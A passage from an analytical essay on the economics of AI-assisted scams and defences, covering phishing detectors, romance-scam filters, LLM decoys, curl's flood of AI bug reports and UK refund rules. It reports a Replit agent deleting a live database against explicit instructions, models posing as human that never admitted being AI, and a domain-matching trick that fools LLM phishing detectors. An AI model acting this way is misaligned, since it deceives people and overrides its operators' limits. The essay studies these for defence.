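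A user count also gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe once a week and someone who runs a business with the model. It includes scammers who use ChatGPT but leaves out criminals and honest companies that run open models on their own machines. We can learn almost nothing about reliability from it, because people can use the model for tasks that need little, such as finding a recipe or drafting a letter. Most of the growth could come from people who, like spammers, can tolerate errors.

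A fair comparison would cover legal and criminal uses of AI for the same kind of task over the same years. Hao and colleagues have already measured criminal use in email, finding far more AI text in spam than in business email compromise. Researchers could run the same detector on legitimate marketing emails, where errors also do little harm, and on legitimate payment requests, where errors matter more. If tolerance for errors determines who adopts AI first, marketers should use AI about as much as spammers do, and accounts departments about as much as the criminals who impersonate them. If spammers used it much more than marketers, some other feature of crime would have to explain the gap, such as the lack of legal review.

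Such a study would still measure adoption, not benefit. To compare benefits, researchers would need to know how much each use gains over the method it replaced, after accounting for mistakes and checking. For fraud, that means the extra money victims lose because a scammer used AI. For a hospital, it means the number of patients who would otherwise have had a later diagnosis or none, minus the number harmed by the AI. Nobody has compiled these figures for both sides, so the growth claim has not been tested in terms of benefit, which matters most.

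### Unattended work with hidden, costly errors

Unreliability mainly holds back uses of AI where the output takes effect before anyone checks it, a mistake does serious damage, and nobody notices the mistake until later. It is a smaller obstacle when any one of these conditions is missing. For example, a computer can check a proof, the wrong acne cream does little harm, and someone who asked for a recipe can see that it calls for too much salt. Much of what people want from AI lacks at least one of the conditions, including a lot of work that seems too important to give to a system that makes mistakes.

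Rabanser and colleagues describe two failures of AI systems in uses that need reliability. A programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to change it. New York City's chatbot for business owners gave them illegal advice, and gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. The city had put the chatbot into service even though it was unreliable. Much of the harm from bad advice would have fallen on the business owners who followed it, so the city had less reason to wait for a reliable chatbot. When other people bear the harm from an AI system's errors, the people running it may release it to the public without waiting for it to become reliable.

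Some criminal work also needs reliable AI, such as the last stage of an investment scam. More reliable AI will therefore help criminals as well as hospitals, but hospitals have the advantage that they can test it in a trial with 106,000 patients and publish the results.

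## Tests of automated scam detection

Scam detection is another use of AI where mistakes are costly. A bank that blocks a genuine payment may lose the customer, and if it lets a scam through, someone may lose their savings. Scammers can fail most of the time and still profit, which seems to put defenders at a disadvantage. However, how accurate the defenders' AI has to be depends on how rare scams are and what happens after an alarm.

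### Why rare scams cause so many false alarms

Suppose a mail provider checks a million messages, of which 1,000 are scams. Its filter catches 97% of the scams and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate messages. It stops 970 scams, misses 30 and raises 999 false alarms. The filter classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly, but slightly more than half of the messages it flags are legitimate.

In general, the share of flagged messages that really are scams is

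*d* · *tp* / (*d* · *tp* + (1 − *d*) · *fp*)

where *d* is the share of all messages that are scams, *tp* is the share of scams that the filter catches, and *fp* is the share of legitimate messages that it flags. Herley used the same three quantities for a scammer looking for rare victims. If one message in 100 were a scam, the same filter would be right about 91% of the messages it flagged. With one in 1,000, it could wrongly flag only about one legitimate message in 100,000 if 99% of its alarms were to be correct.

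A bank may not need nearly that much accuracy. Suppose it gets the first filter's results on a million payments, and each scam it stops saves $1,000. Phoning the customer about every flagged payment, at $10 a call, would cost about $20,000 and save up to $970,000, even though half the calls would be unnecessary. But if the bank closes the accounts automatically, and each wrongful closure costs $2,000 in lost business, the false alarms cost about $2 million, twice what the filter saves.

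A mail provider that wrongly moves a message to the junk folder does little harm if the recipient looks there, but much more if the message was a job offer that nobody saw. Small forums have a harder choice when they decide whom to give accounts. Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run one, suspected that a marketing company was using an LLM to write plausible applications. Kingsbury wrote, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".

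The 30 missed scams are easier for the mail provider to accept, because the victims bear the loss. The filter still helps recipients, since a scammer has to send 33 times as many messages to reach the same number of people. But sending more email costs him very little, so he may well do it.

### What detectors caught

Heiding and colleagues tested whether an LLM could both write phishing emails and recognise them. For the recognition test, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

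Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 381 legitimate emails, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.8%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to the Utah prescriptions. At that rate, the mail provider would get about 8,000 false alarms, or eight for every scam it caught. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 legitimate emails with no false alarms.

The 97.25% detection rate is also less general than it looks, because 301 of the 363 phishing emails came from the researchers' own tool, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 101 of those itself. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so the text may contain nothing for a detector to find.

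A larger test found that a detector's performance can depend heavily on its instructions. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) had 11 models act as email assistants that decide whether to follow a link. Each judged 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all synthetic, under ten sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini missed fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first and 97% when they emphasised efficiency. Once Litvak penalised false alarms, only four of the 110 combinations of model and instructions looked fit to use.

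The most successful instructions told the models to look for specific warning signs, above all a link to a different domain from the sender's. With these instructions, the models caught up to 93.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the legitimate ones. Among the provider's million messages, that would produce about 38,000 false alarms, or 40 for each scam caught. The false alarm rate could be higher on real mail, because companies often link to outside services, while 98.4% of the legitimate emails in Litvak's test linked to the sender's own domain. But Litvak chose phishing links that were hard to recognise, many on trusted services such as Google Docs, so the same instructions might catch a larger share of ordinary phishing emails.

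Attackers can also get around the rule by registering a domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link, so that the two match. On such emails, detection rates under the best instructions fell by up to half. The models had followed their instructions correctly, since their explanations usually cited the matching domains as a sign that the email was genuine. Heiding and colleagues' estimate of a scammer's costs already includes a cent per email for domains, which suggests that this workaround is cheap. Litvak recommends giving detectors outside information, such as how recently the domain was registered.

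### Scams that look like friendship

Romance scams are harder to detect because the messages may contain nothing suspicious for weeks. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that AI companies offer to developers. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 conversations of each of four kinds. The romance scam conversations covered seven days and ended before the scammer asked for money. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

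| Type of conversation | Flagged by Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's filter | Flagged by Google's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-sales scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every message that the filters flagged in the romance scams was harmless. OpenAI's filter, for example, classified a message containing "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. So none of the filters correctly identified a romance scam. OpenAI's filter flagged these conversations much more often than ordinary chats, but a week-long romance conversation contains hundreds of messages, and the filter can wrongly flag any of them.

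The OpenAI and Google filters mainly screen for abusive language, so their results are weak evidence of how well a purpose-built scam detector would work. Llama Guard's results are more informative. It recognised threats about unpaid tax and demands to return an overpayment, but not a scam that used only kindness.

A suspicious victim also can't rely on asking whether they are talking to a bot. Gressel and colleagues told three leading models to pose as human, then asked each one five versions of that question, 20 times per version. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from an AI.

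They recommend that detectors follow a whole conversation and look for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. Ma and colleagues tested a related idea at a later stage, when a bank has flagged a payment and calls the customer. Their system reads the customer's side of the call and tries to identify which of 18 kinds of scam it is. When the customer first mentions evidence of a scam, the system identifies the right kind 56–58% of the time. One more reply adds 11 to 16 percentage points, and after six more the accuracy is 78–79%.

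The 1,115 calls were synthetic, although a security company based them on real fraud investigations. The accuracy figures measure how well the system sorts scams by type, not how rarely it accuses an honest customer. Still, defenders' records gave the system a clear advantage. Ma and colleagues first trained it on 37,569 labelled reports from the public, and it identified the kind of scam about 75% of the time overall. GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, did so 54% of the time when given a few examples.

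Talking to customers after a first filter also makes false alarms less of a problem, because scams are no longer rare among the flagged payments. In the bank example, 970 of the 1,969 flagged payments were scams. If the bank used follow-up calls to identify 90% of those scams and wrongly accused 5% of the honest customers (both rates are invented), it would stop 873 scams and block about 50 legitimate payments. That is about 17 correct blocks for every wrong one, even though neither step is very accurate on its own.

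### Decoys that answer scammers

Herley's model suggests a defence that needs little accuracy. If attackers' false positives make a scam unprofitable, defenders can create more of them by posing as victims. People have done this by hand for years, a practice called *scam-baiting*, and an LLM can now write the replies. The operator loses almost nothing when a decoy fails to fool a scammer, and so can tolerate errors much as a spammer can.

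*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that used ChatGPT to play ten fake victims over five months. The system wrote to 2,638 addresses that had sent scam emails, and 48.7% of them answered. About half of the addresses that did not answer were no longer active. In 466 conversations, or 17.7% of those the system started, the scammer revealed details of an account for receiving money, such as a money mule's bank account. Half of these disclosures came within about three days.

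For safety, staff checked every message before sending it. For the first 120 days, they sent the LLM's replies unedited, and 17.8% of the conversations produced account details. Over the next 34 days, they could edit the replies, and the rate was 17.3%. The two periods may have differed in other ways, but there is no sign that the LLM's mistakes prevented many disclosures. The decoys sent about 20 messages for each disclosure of account details, so if each check takes 30 seconds, staff spend about ten minutes checking messages per disclosure.

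Siadati and colleagues passed the information to financial institutions, which matters more than wasting the scammers' time. The scammer in the earlier example pays 20 cents per conversation, talks to all 10,000 people on his list and makes a profit of about $16,000. Decoys that only waste his LLM's time cost him 20 cents each, so defenders would need about 80,000 of them to wipe out his profit. If each decoy also has a 17.7% chance of exposing a payment account worth $2,000 to him, it costs him about $354 on average, and defenders need only about 45.

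The second number is optimistic. It is based on the assumptions that every disclosure reveals a different account, that the bank closes the account before much money passes through, and that the scammer carries on as before, though he would probably become more careful about whom he trusts.

Satyam and colleagues simulated how scammers react to decoys. After every message, the simulated scammer updates his estimate of the chance that he is talking to a decoy and decides whether to continue. Scamming becomes unprofitable when decoys make up about 55–60% of his contacts. Defenders learn most when the share is about 45%, because above that scammers abandon so many conversations that few decoys obtain account details.

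These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed costs. Each exchange with a decoy costs the simulated scammer a twentieth of what a victim pays, far more than an LLM would cost him. A scammer with cheaper conversations could tolerate more wasted time, but he would still lose the accounts, which the model tracks separately from his profit.

Satyam and colleagues also conclude that the arms race favours defenders when both sides improve at the same pace. In the runs they describe as equally paced, the share of decoys that obtain account details rises from 23% to 37%. But the decoys improve faster than the scammers in these runs. Their skill at imitating victims exceeds the scammers' skill at spotting them at every step after the start, and the final values are 0.75 and 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1. The scammer's average profit per conversation also rises slightly, from 14.8 to 18.4 in the model's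 units. In this model, better decoys give banks more information, but scammers earn less only if the banks act on it.

### When people must check every report

Some defenders can't leave decisions to a filter. The makers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have to judge every report of a security flaw themselves, because ignoring a real one could endanger everyone who uses the program. They began paying rewards for genuine reports in 2019, and by mid-2025 they had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, or about $1,100 each.

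LLMs then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and only 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. In earlier years about one in six reports had been genuine, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

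Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At a 5% success rate, that is 30 to 240 hours for every real flaw found. The sender might have spent a few minutes. If a report has even a 1% chance of earning $1,100, it is worth $11 to the sender on average, and he loses nothing when it is wrong. Banning senders achieved little because they could open new accounts.

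Obvious AI slop can't account for the whole decline, though. Without that 20%, the genuine share would have been only about 6%. Stenberg also complained of more bad reports that seemed to come from people, although he suspected AI had helped with many of them.

The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026. By April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the slop was no longer a problem, and 15–16% of reports were again genuine vulnerabilities. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. But the number of reports had doubled, and by May the team was receiving more than one a day, according to a post quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026). One report a day, with 15% genuine, yields about one real vulnerability a week, compared with one every ten weeks at the mid-2025 rate of two reports a week, with 5% genuine.

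Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Ending the rewards may have helped by discouraging careless senders. But the maintainers of other projects, including glibc, Vim and Node.js, described the same trend in their projects, which curl's decision can't explain.

Better reports increased the team's workload. In the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimated that each issue takes hours to days and noted that good reports take longer than bad ones. He wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), that about ten reports arrived per day in late October and that he spent most of a week sorting them. The project then made all low- and medium-severity reports public, which lets outsiders help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that the main developers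 were close to the limit of what they could handle.

Even sophisticated tools need human checking. Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but after hours of review Stenberg and his colleagues agreed with only one. In November, a free Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. It rated 44 of them low severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

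Error tolerance explains the surge of reports in 2025 fairly well, because senders lost little by being wrong and left the checking to somebody else. It doesn't explain the larger surge in 2026, when reports were "typically accurate and correct", as Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026). AI had made reports much easier to produce but not much easier to check, which can overwhelm reviewers whether the reports are good or bad.

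### When more AI on both sides helps defenders

The flood of accurate reports is still good for curl's users, because the team can fix the flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied this kind of situation, in which attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on flawed software, growing investment on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders once investment is high enough.

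A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. Defenders fix everything they find. The average number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders have not fixed is

100 · *p* · (1 − *p*).

If attackers and defenders each find 10% of 100 flaws, attackers have nine to use. They have 25 at 50%, nine again at 90%, and one at 99%. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that.

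This assumes that defenders have time to fix the flaws they find. Suppose both sides find 90% of the flaws, but overworked maintainers fix only half of theirs. Attackers then have about 50 flaws to use, twice as many as at the worst point in the first calculation. Stenberg warned in April that attackers could use the same tools before projects had the time and staff to catch up, and that users would then be slow to install the fixes. More developers to review reports might therefore protect users better than another tool for finding flaws.

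Defenders against scams don't get the same lasting benefit from each success. Blocking one scam message leaves the recipient just as vulnerable to the next, so filters have to keep improving as attacks increase. The scammer in the earlier example found about three times as many victims once an LLM handled the conversations. To offset that increase, a filter that missed 3% of scams would have to miss only 1%, without raising more false alarms.

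The number of decoys also has to grow with the number of people scammers contact. When Satyam and colleagues spread the same number of decoys over eight times as many contacts, the scammer's average profit per conversation nearly doubled. He still ran out of payment accounts in every simulated campaign, but only because he had 50 and could not replace them. Real gangs can recruit more money mules. Closing an account is therefore less permanent than fixing a software flaw, but it forces the scammer to find and pay for a new account, even if his conversations have become cheap.

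## Measured effects of defences that raise costs or block payment

Scammers have to pay to open accounts and to contact people from them, and they have to move the victims' money where the victims can't get it back. Defenders have tried to interfere with each of these steps. Some governments have also changed who bears the loss when a scam succeeds, which doesn't directly cost scammers anything but gives banks a reason to stop them.

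### Postage for email

In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for every email. A few seconds of computing per email is no burden to somebody who sends thirty a day, but it severely limits a spammer who wants to send millions. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be.

Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who buys his own computers. Each computer cost him about $1 a day for hardware, electricity and an internet connection, and he wanted to make a profit of $1 a day from it, so it had to bring in $2. Spammers charged advertisers around 0.005 cents per email at the time, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level. An advertiser who made one sale per 33,000 emails could afford that if each sale brought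 in more than $33 in profit. At 0.1 cents per email, the spammer would earn his $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day from each computer. To limit a computer to that number, the puzzle it must solve for each email has to take about 43 seconds.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which would need an exemption. The limit was 33 times that number. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles ran four times as fast on some computers as on others, which reduced the gap to about eightfold.

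It shrinks further if spammers use other people's computers. If they controlled a million infected machines, each machine would have to be limited to 250 emails a day to bring spam down to 1% of legitimate mail. Each puzzle would then take almost six minutes to solve, and an average user would already be sending a quarter of the daily limit.

Email use varies from person to person, though. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, and between 0.6% and 1.6% of them would have exceeded the daily limit. Hourly limits would have caught 5% to 13%, because many people switch on their computer and send all their email at once. According to a post on CircleID, Dwork herself later agreed that infected machines made the idea unusable.

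Storm's figures, which came four years later, suggest that postage would mainly stop the spam that earned least. Its sender earned about 0.0004 cents in commission per email. On a machine that cost $1 a day, a puzzle lasting a third of a second would have used up all of that. The six-minute puzzle would cost only 0.4 cents, whereas Heiding and colleagues' AI phishing made an estimated profit of $1.63 per email. So postage high enough to obstruct one honest user in eight would hardly affect a targeted scam.

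### Identifying the sender

Email providers have put more effort into identifying senders than into charging them. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove that their email comes from the domain shown in the sender's address. Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below 0.3%.

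This makes it harder to send email in a bank's name, but a scammer can still register his own domain and authenticate it correctly. Complaints now count against that domain, so he can't start afresh with every message. But Heiding and colleagues estimate that new domains cost only about a cent per email. The complaint limit probably hinders bulk spammers more than romance scammers, whose targets may be too attached to them to complain.

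Singapore has a similar system for text messages. Since January 2023, organisations have had to register any name they want to show as the sender in place of a phone number. Texts from unregistered names are labelled "Likely-SCAM". This should work well against fake bank alerts, which need the bank's name to be convincing. But the registry doesn't cover friendly "wrong number" texts, which come from ordinary phone numbers, or some messaging apps, which scammers can use instead. A fall in reported text-message scams is therefore poor evidence that the registry reduces fraud unless reports from messaging apps are counted too.

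Both systems put some burden on honest senders. A small charity with badly configured email may find that its newsletter no longer arrives, and may not know why. But it can fix the problem once, whereas it would have to pay postage on every message.

### The price of a fake account

Most online platforms ask new users for a phone number and text them a code. Dealers with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced a daily index of code prices in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The figures below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) and cover the year to July 2025.

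| Country of the phone number | Average price per code |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

A code for a Japanese number costs about 60 times as much as one for a Russian number. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing countries that differ in many other ways. Tracking prices in one country before and after it changes its rules would be a better test. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the researchers note that their index could track its effects.

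Even if a country makes its own numbers expensive, scammers may be able to use numbers from elsewhere. Someone can register a Facebook account in one country and use it to post about another, and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, so a foreign one may look suspicious. This would explain why verification codes cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but only about 10 cents for Meta's other platforms or X. It would also explain why, in the month before 61 national elections, prices in the country holding the vote rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. National SIM rules should therefore protect people better on WhatsApp than on Facebook.

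After Russia outlawed registering accounts for third parties, dealers stopped selling codes for Russian numbers in September 2025, but dealers in Russia kept selling codes for numbers from other countries.

A working account can also cost more than the listed price. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large dealer worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. If buyers have to pay for failures, a 26-cent code from the first dealer costs about $1.24 per success. Much of the difference between dealers comes from the type of phone number, because platforms now recognise many of the virtual numbers sold to businesses. By recognising such numbers, a platform can raise the price of fake accounts without any change in the law.

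But the effect may not last. Some years ago, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 dealers and helped Twitter find and suspend others made in the same way. Immediately after the purge, 90% of the accounts they bought were suspended on arrival, so a working account cost ten times as much as it would have if every account worked. Two weeks later the share had fallen to 50%, so a working account cost only twice as much as it would have if every account worked.

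Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, told The Jerusalem Post that "the costs are absolutely trivial". For a scammer who holds long conversations, this would be true even at the Japanese price of $4.93 per code, which adds about 5 cents to each conversation if an account lasts for 100. As in the marketplace scam, the cost becomes serious only if the platform closes accounts quickly.

Identity checks on SIM cards also have a drawback that the index doesn't measure. They require identification from everyone who buys a phone number, including people who have none and people with good reason to stay anonymous. A platform that closes accounts sooner will close more genuine ones by mistake, and their owners will have to convince the platform that they are real.

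### Refusals and bans by AI companies

An AI company can train its models to refuse to run scams, and it can ban customers who try. How much a refusal hinders a scammer depends on how well the best model that won't refuse performs. In Squire's marketplace experiment, the most successful model almost never refused, so losing access to the models that refused more often would not have hurt a scammer's results.

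The loss is larger on tasks where the most capable models do better. Judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, a propagandist who had to switch to a small open model with extra training would have kept about three quarters of the persuasive effect, but would have had to train and run the model, which some people can't do. Refusals therefore delay misuse and keep out less skilled people. They can't permanently keep a capability from criminals once someone has released a model that has it, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

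Bans by AI companies have the same weakness as other account closures. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index lists phone verifications for OpenAI alongside those for social networks, according to its *Methodology*. If the company can't connect the new account to the old one, a ban costs the scammer little more than another verification code. A ban is more useful when the company also uses what it saw on the account. Anthropic and OpenAI both traced campaigns from their own customers' activity to fake accounts and websites elsewhere, and a platform or bank can act on such a lead even if the operator has moved to a different model.

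Refusals also block legitimate uses. Universities send staff fake phishing emails for training, and the system that Siadati and colleagues used against scammers had ChatGPT lie about its identity in every conversation. A model that refused all deception would have been no use for either. Czybik and colleagues avoided refusals by running open models on private machines, which is also the obvious way for criminals to avoid them.

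### Closing the card accounts

The online pharmacies needed acquiring banks, which were much scarcer than email addresses or web domains. An *acquiring bank* provides the account a shop needs to take card payments, and collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. In 2011, researchers bought drugs, watches and software advertised in spam and asked the bank that had issued their cards where the money went. Three acquiring banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

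Some of the same researchers later studied what happened when companies began to act on this finding. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) explains that a spammer can replace a blocked web domain within minutes for a few dollars, but may need weeks to find a new bank. Banks that accept such risky customers also commonly hold back 10% of a shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days in case buyers demand refunds, and a shop whose account is closed may never get that money back.

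According to its books, RX-Promotion sold about $1.1 million of drugs a month and kept 16% as profit. If all its sales had gone through one bank that held back 10%, the bank would have been holding between $330,000 and $670,000 at any time. Losing that money would have cost RX-Promotion two to four months' profit, plus the sales lost while it looked for another bank.

To cut off a counterfeit shop's payments, a brand owner bought a fake of its own product, found out which bank had taken the payment, and complained to the card network. The network could fine the bank or eventually exclude it. In all but a handful of cases, the shop's account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. Each purchase cost the brand owner a few tens of dollars.

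McCoy and colleagues made 429 successful purchases from 40 pharmacy and software programmes over two years. When an account went out of use, they recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme.

| Next purchase | After no known complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
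| Never succeeded again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly pushed programmes out of their banks. The table is weaker evidence that they put anybody out of business, because the overall share that never took another payment was almost the same in both columns. Among pharmacies it was lower after a complaint, at 4 of 32 accounts compared with 26 of 141. Among software sellers it was higher, at 6 of 16 compared with 8 of 44, but there were so few accounts that the gap could be chance. The comparison is also imperfect because accounts in the first column had closed too, for unknown reasons, and some purchases may have failed because the shop had spotted an undercover buyer.

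The sellers' messages to each other are more convincing evidence. A large software company had complained about every programme selling counterfeit software that it could find, and then about each new account they opened, until banks expected trouble from any of them. In late November 2011, one programme told its advertisers that it was closing until it found a new bank. A forum member wrote that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later reported that all the software programmes had closed. One pharmacy advertiser wrote that Visa "is burning us with napalm", but complaints about pharmacies were less consistent and most pharmacies survived.

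The survivors adapted in ways that reduced their sales. Some phoned new customers or demanded a copy of their driving licence to keep out undercover buyers. One advertiser said only about 10% of his orders now went through. Others sold generic drugs under names that few customers recognised, so that brand owners had no grounds for complaint. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks. Many pharmacies also disguised their business. At the start of the study, about 90% of their transactions carried the correct code for drugs, but by the last two months around 70% were labelled as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics.

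This success would be harder to repeat today. Opening a merchant account has become quicker and requires less information, according to *Transaction Laundering* (2023), a guide by LegitScript, which sells checks on merchants. This helps honest shops, and tightening the rules again would remove that benefit. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience of Purchase Scams* describes how scam networks now hide the links between their websites and the accounts that collect the money, so one test purchase may reveal less than it used to.

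Cryptocurrency is a bigger change. Some of the software sellers tried Bitcoin in 2012, but it failed because their customers wanted to pay by card and wouldn't go to much trouble for cheap software. A fraud victim who believes he is about to make a fortune will go to that trouble, especially if a scammer posing as a friend patiently talks him through each step. Card networks have little influence over that payment.

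### Making banks pay

British banks call it *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud when a scammer persuades a victim to make a bank transfer. Until October 2024, victims depended on a voluntary code for refunds. In 2023, the banks that had signed it refunded 68% of what their customers lost, while most others refunded 17%. With or without the code, the bank that received the money generally paid nothing. In the break-even formula, somebody else bore its losses, so it had little reason to spend money on catching mules.

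Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. They can deduct up to £100, and they can refuse customers who were grossly careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after some banks objected. The reduction matters less than its size suggests, because more than 99% of eligible claims fall below £85,000. The rule's exclusion of international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges matters more.

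The rule is still in force. By the end of March 2026, customers had made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were eligible, and banks had returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). When losses that the rule doesn't cover are included, refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%.

A refund takes nothing from the scammer, so refunding victims does not necessarily reduce fraud. Sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to find out whether the rule reduced fraud. The evaluation compared the first year under the rule with 2023, counting scams by the date they happened.

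| | 2023 | First year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

After adjusting for the time of year, Frontier Economics found that monthly losses were about 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. (The regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, also credits the policy with nearly 35,000 fewer scams. That is easy to confuse with the 34,700 payments a month that remained.)

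Fraud fell most at the firms that had received the most of it relative to their size, and these firms had the most to lose from paying half of every refund. This is the best evidence that the rule contributed. The five banks and payment firms with the highest rates cut fraud by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut it by 23% at most. One firm that had not signed the old code told the evaluators that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls.

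Two things weaken this evidence. First, firms with unusually high fraud rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next even if nobody does anything, because their high rates were partly bad luck. That could hardly explain a fall of 94%, but it would exaggerate the contrast between the two groups. Second, losses were already falling before the rule started in October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) puts them at £145 million in the first half of that year, 18% less than a year earlier. Banks had known the final terms since December 2023 and may have acted early, which is how Frontier Economics treats those months. If they did not, most of the fall came before the rule and had other causes.

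But the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' own association, recorded an increase in APP fraud claims in 2025 and concluded that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud". Both this increase and Frontier Economics' estimate can be right. UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, and victims of investment scams may take around 18 months to report them, so many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. Frontier Economics' estimate counts only scams that victims reported within six months.

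As a result, nobody can yet tell whether the rule has reduced investment scams. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports that these were the largest category in UK Finance's figures, with losses up 40% to £221.5 million. They are also the scams in which an LLM could save the most labour. The delay may hurt victims too, because the rule covers only scams reported within 13 months.

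Some fraud has probably moved to where the rule doesn't apply. Losses through international transfers were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, more than half of the £73 million moved to international transfers. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, and Frontier Economics' 21% already takes most of them into account.

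Prevention, claims handling and reporting cost the industry an estimated £44–56 million a year. Subtracting that from the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net gain of £17–29 million. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for reductions in scams that victims have not yet reported and subtracts the £39 million increase in international fraud, which gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics argues that the true figure is probably higher, because fraud would otherwise have grown, partly through AI. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much fraud would have grown. The calculation also leaves out the distress that victims were spared and the nuisance to honest customers whose payments banks delayed or questioned.

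So far, the refund rule has not led to the carelessness and invented claims that many people feared. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for carelessness and 0.5% by value as fraudulent, though some suspect more fraud than they can prove. In a survey three months after the rule began, only 24% of consumers had heard of it, so the low figures may reflect lack of awareness more than how people behave when they know they will be refunded.

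UK Finance's main complaint is that only banks pay, although most scams start on social media or over the phone. Under the British rule, a platform that carries a fake investment advertisement bears none of the victim's loss and may earn money from the advertisement. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, tries to deal with this by allowing the government to impose duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams on whole industries, including banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Companies that fail in those duties face heavy fines and may have to compensate victims, so more companies have a reason to act than under the British rule. But victims have no general right to a refund, and it can be hard to show that a particular company was at fault, so they have less certainty than British victims do.

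The British rule may change. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the Payment Systems Regulator plans a formal consultation for December 2026, mainly because customers of different banks still get very different results.

### One scam budget

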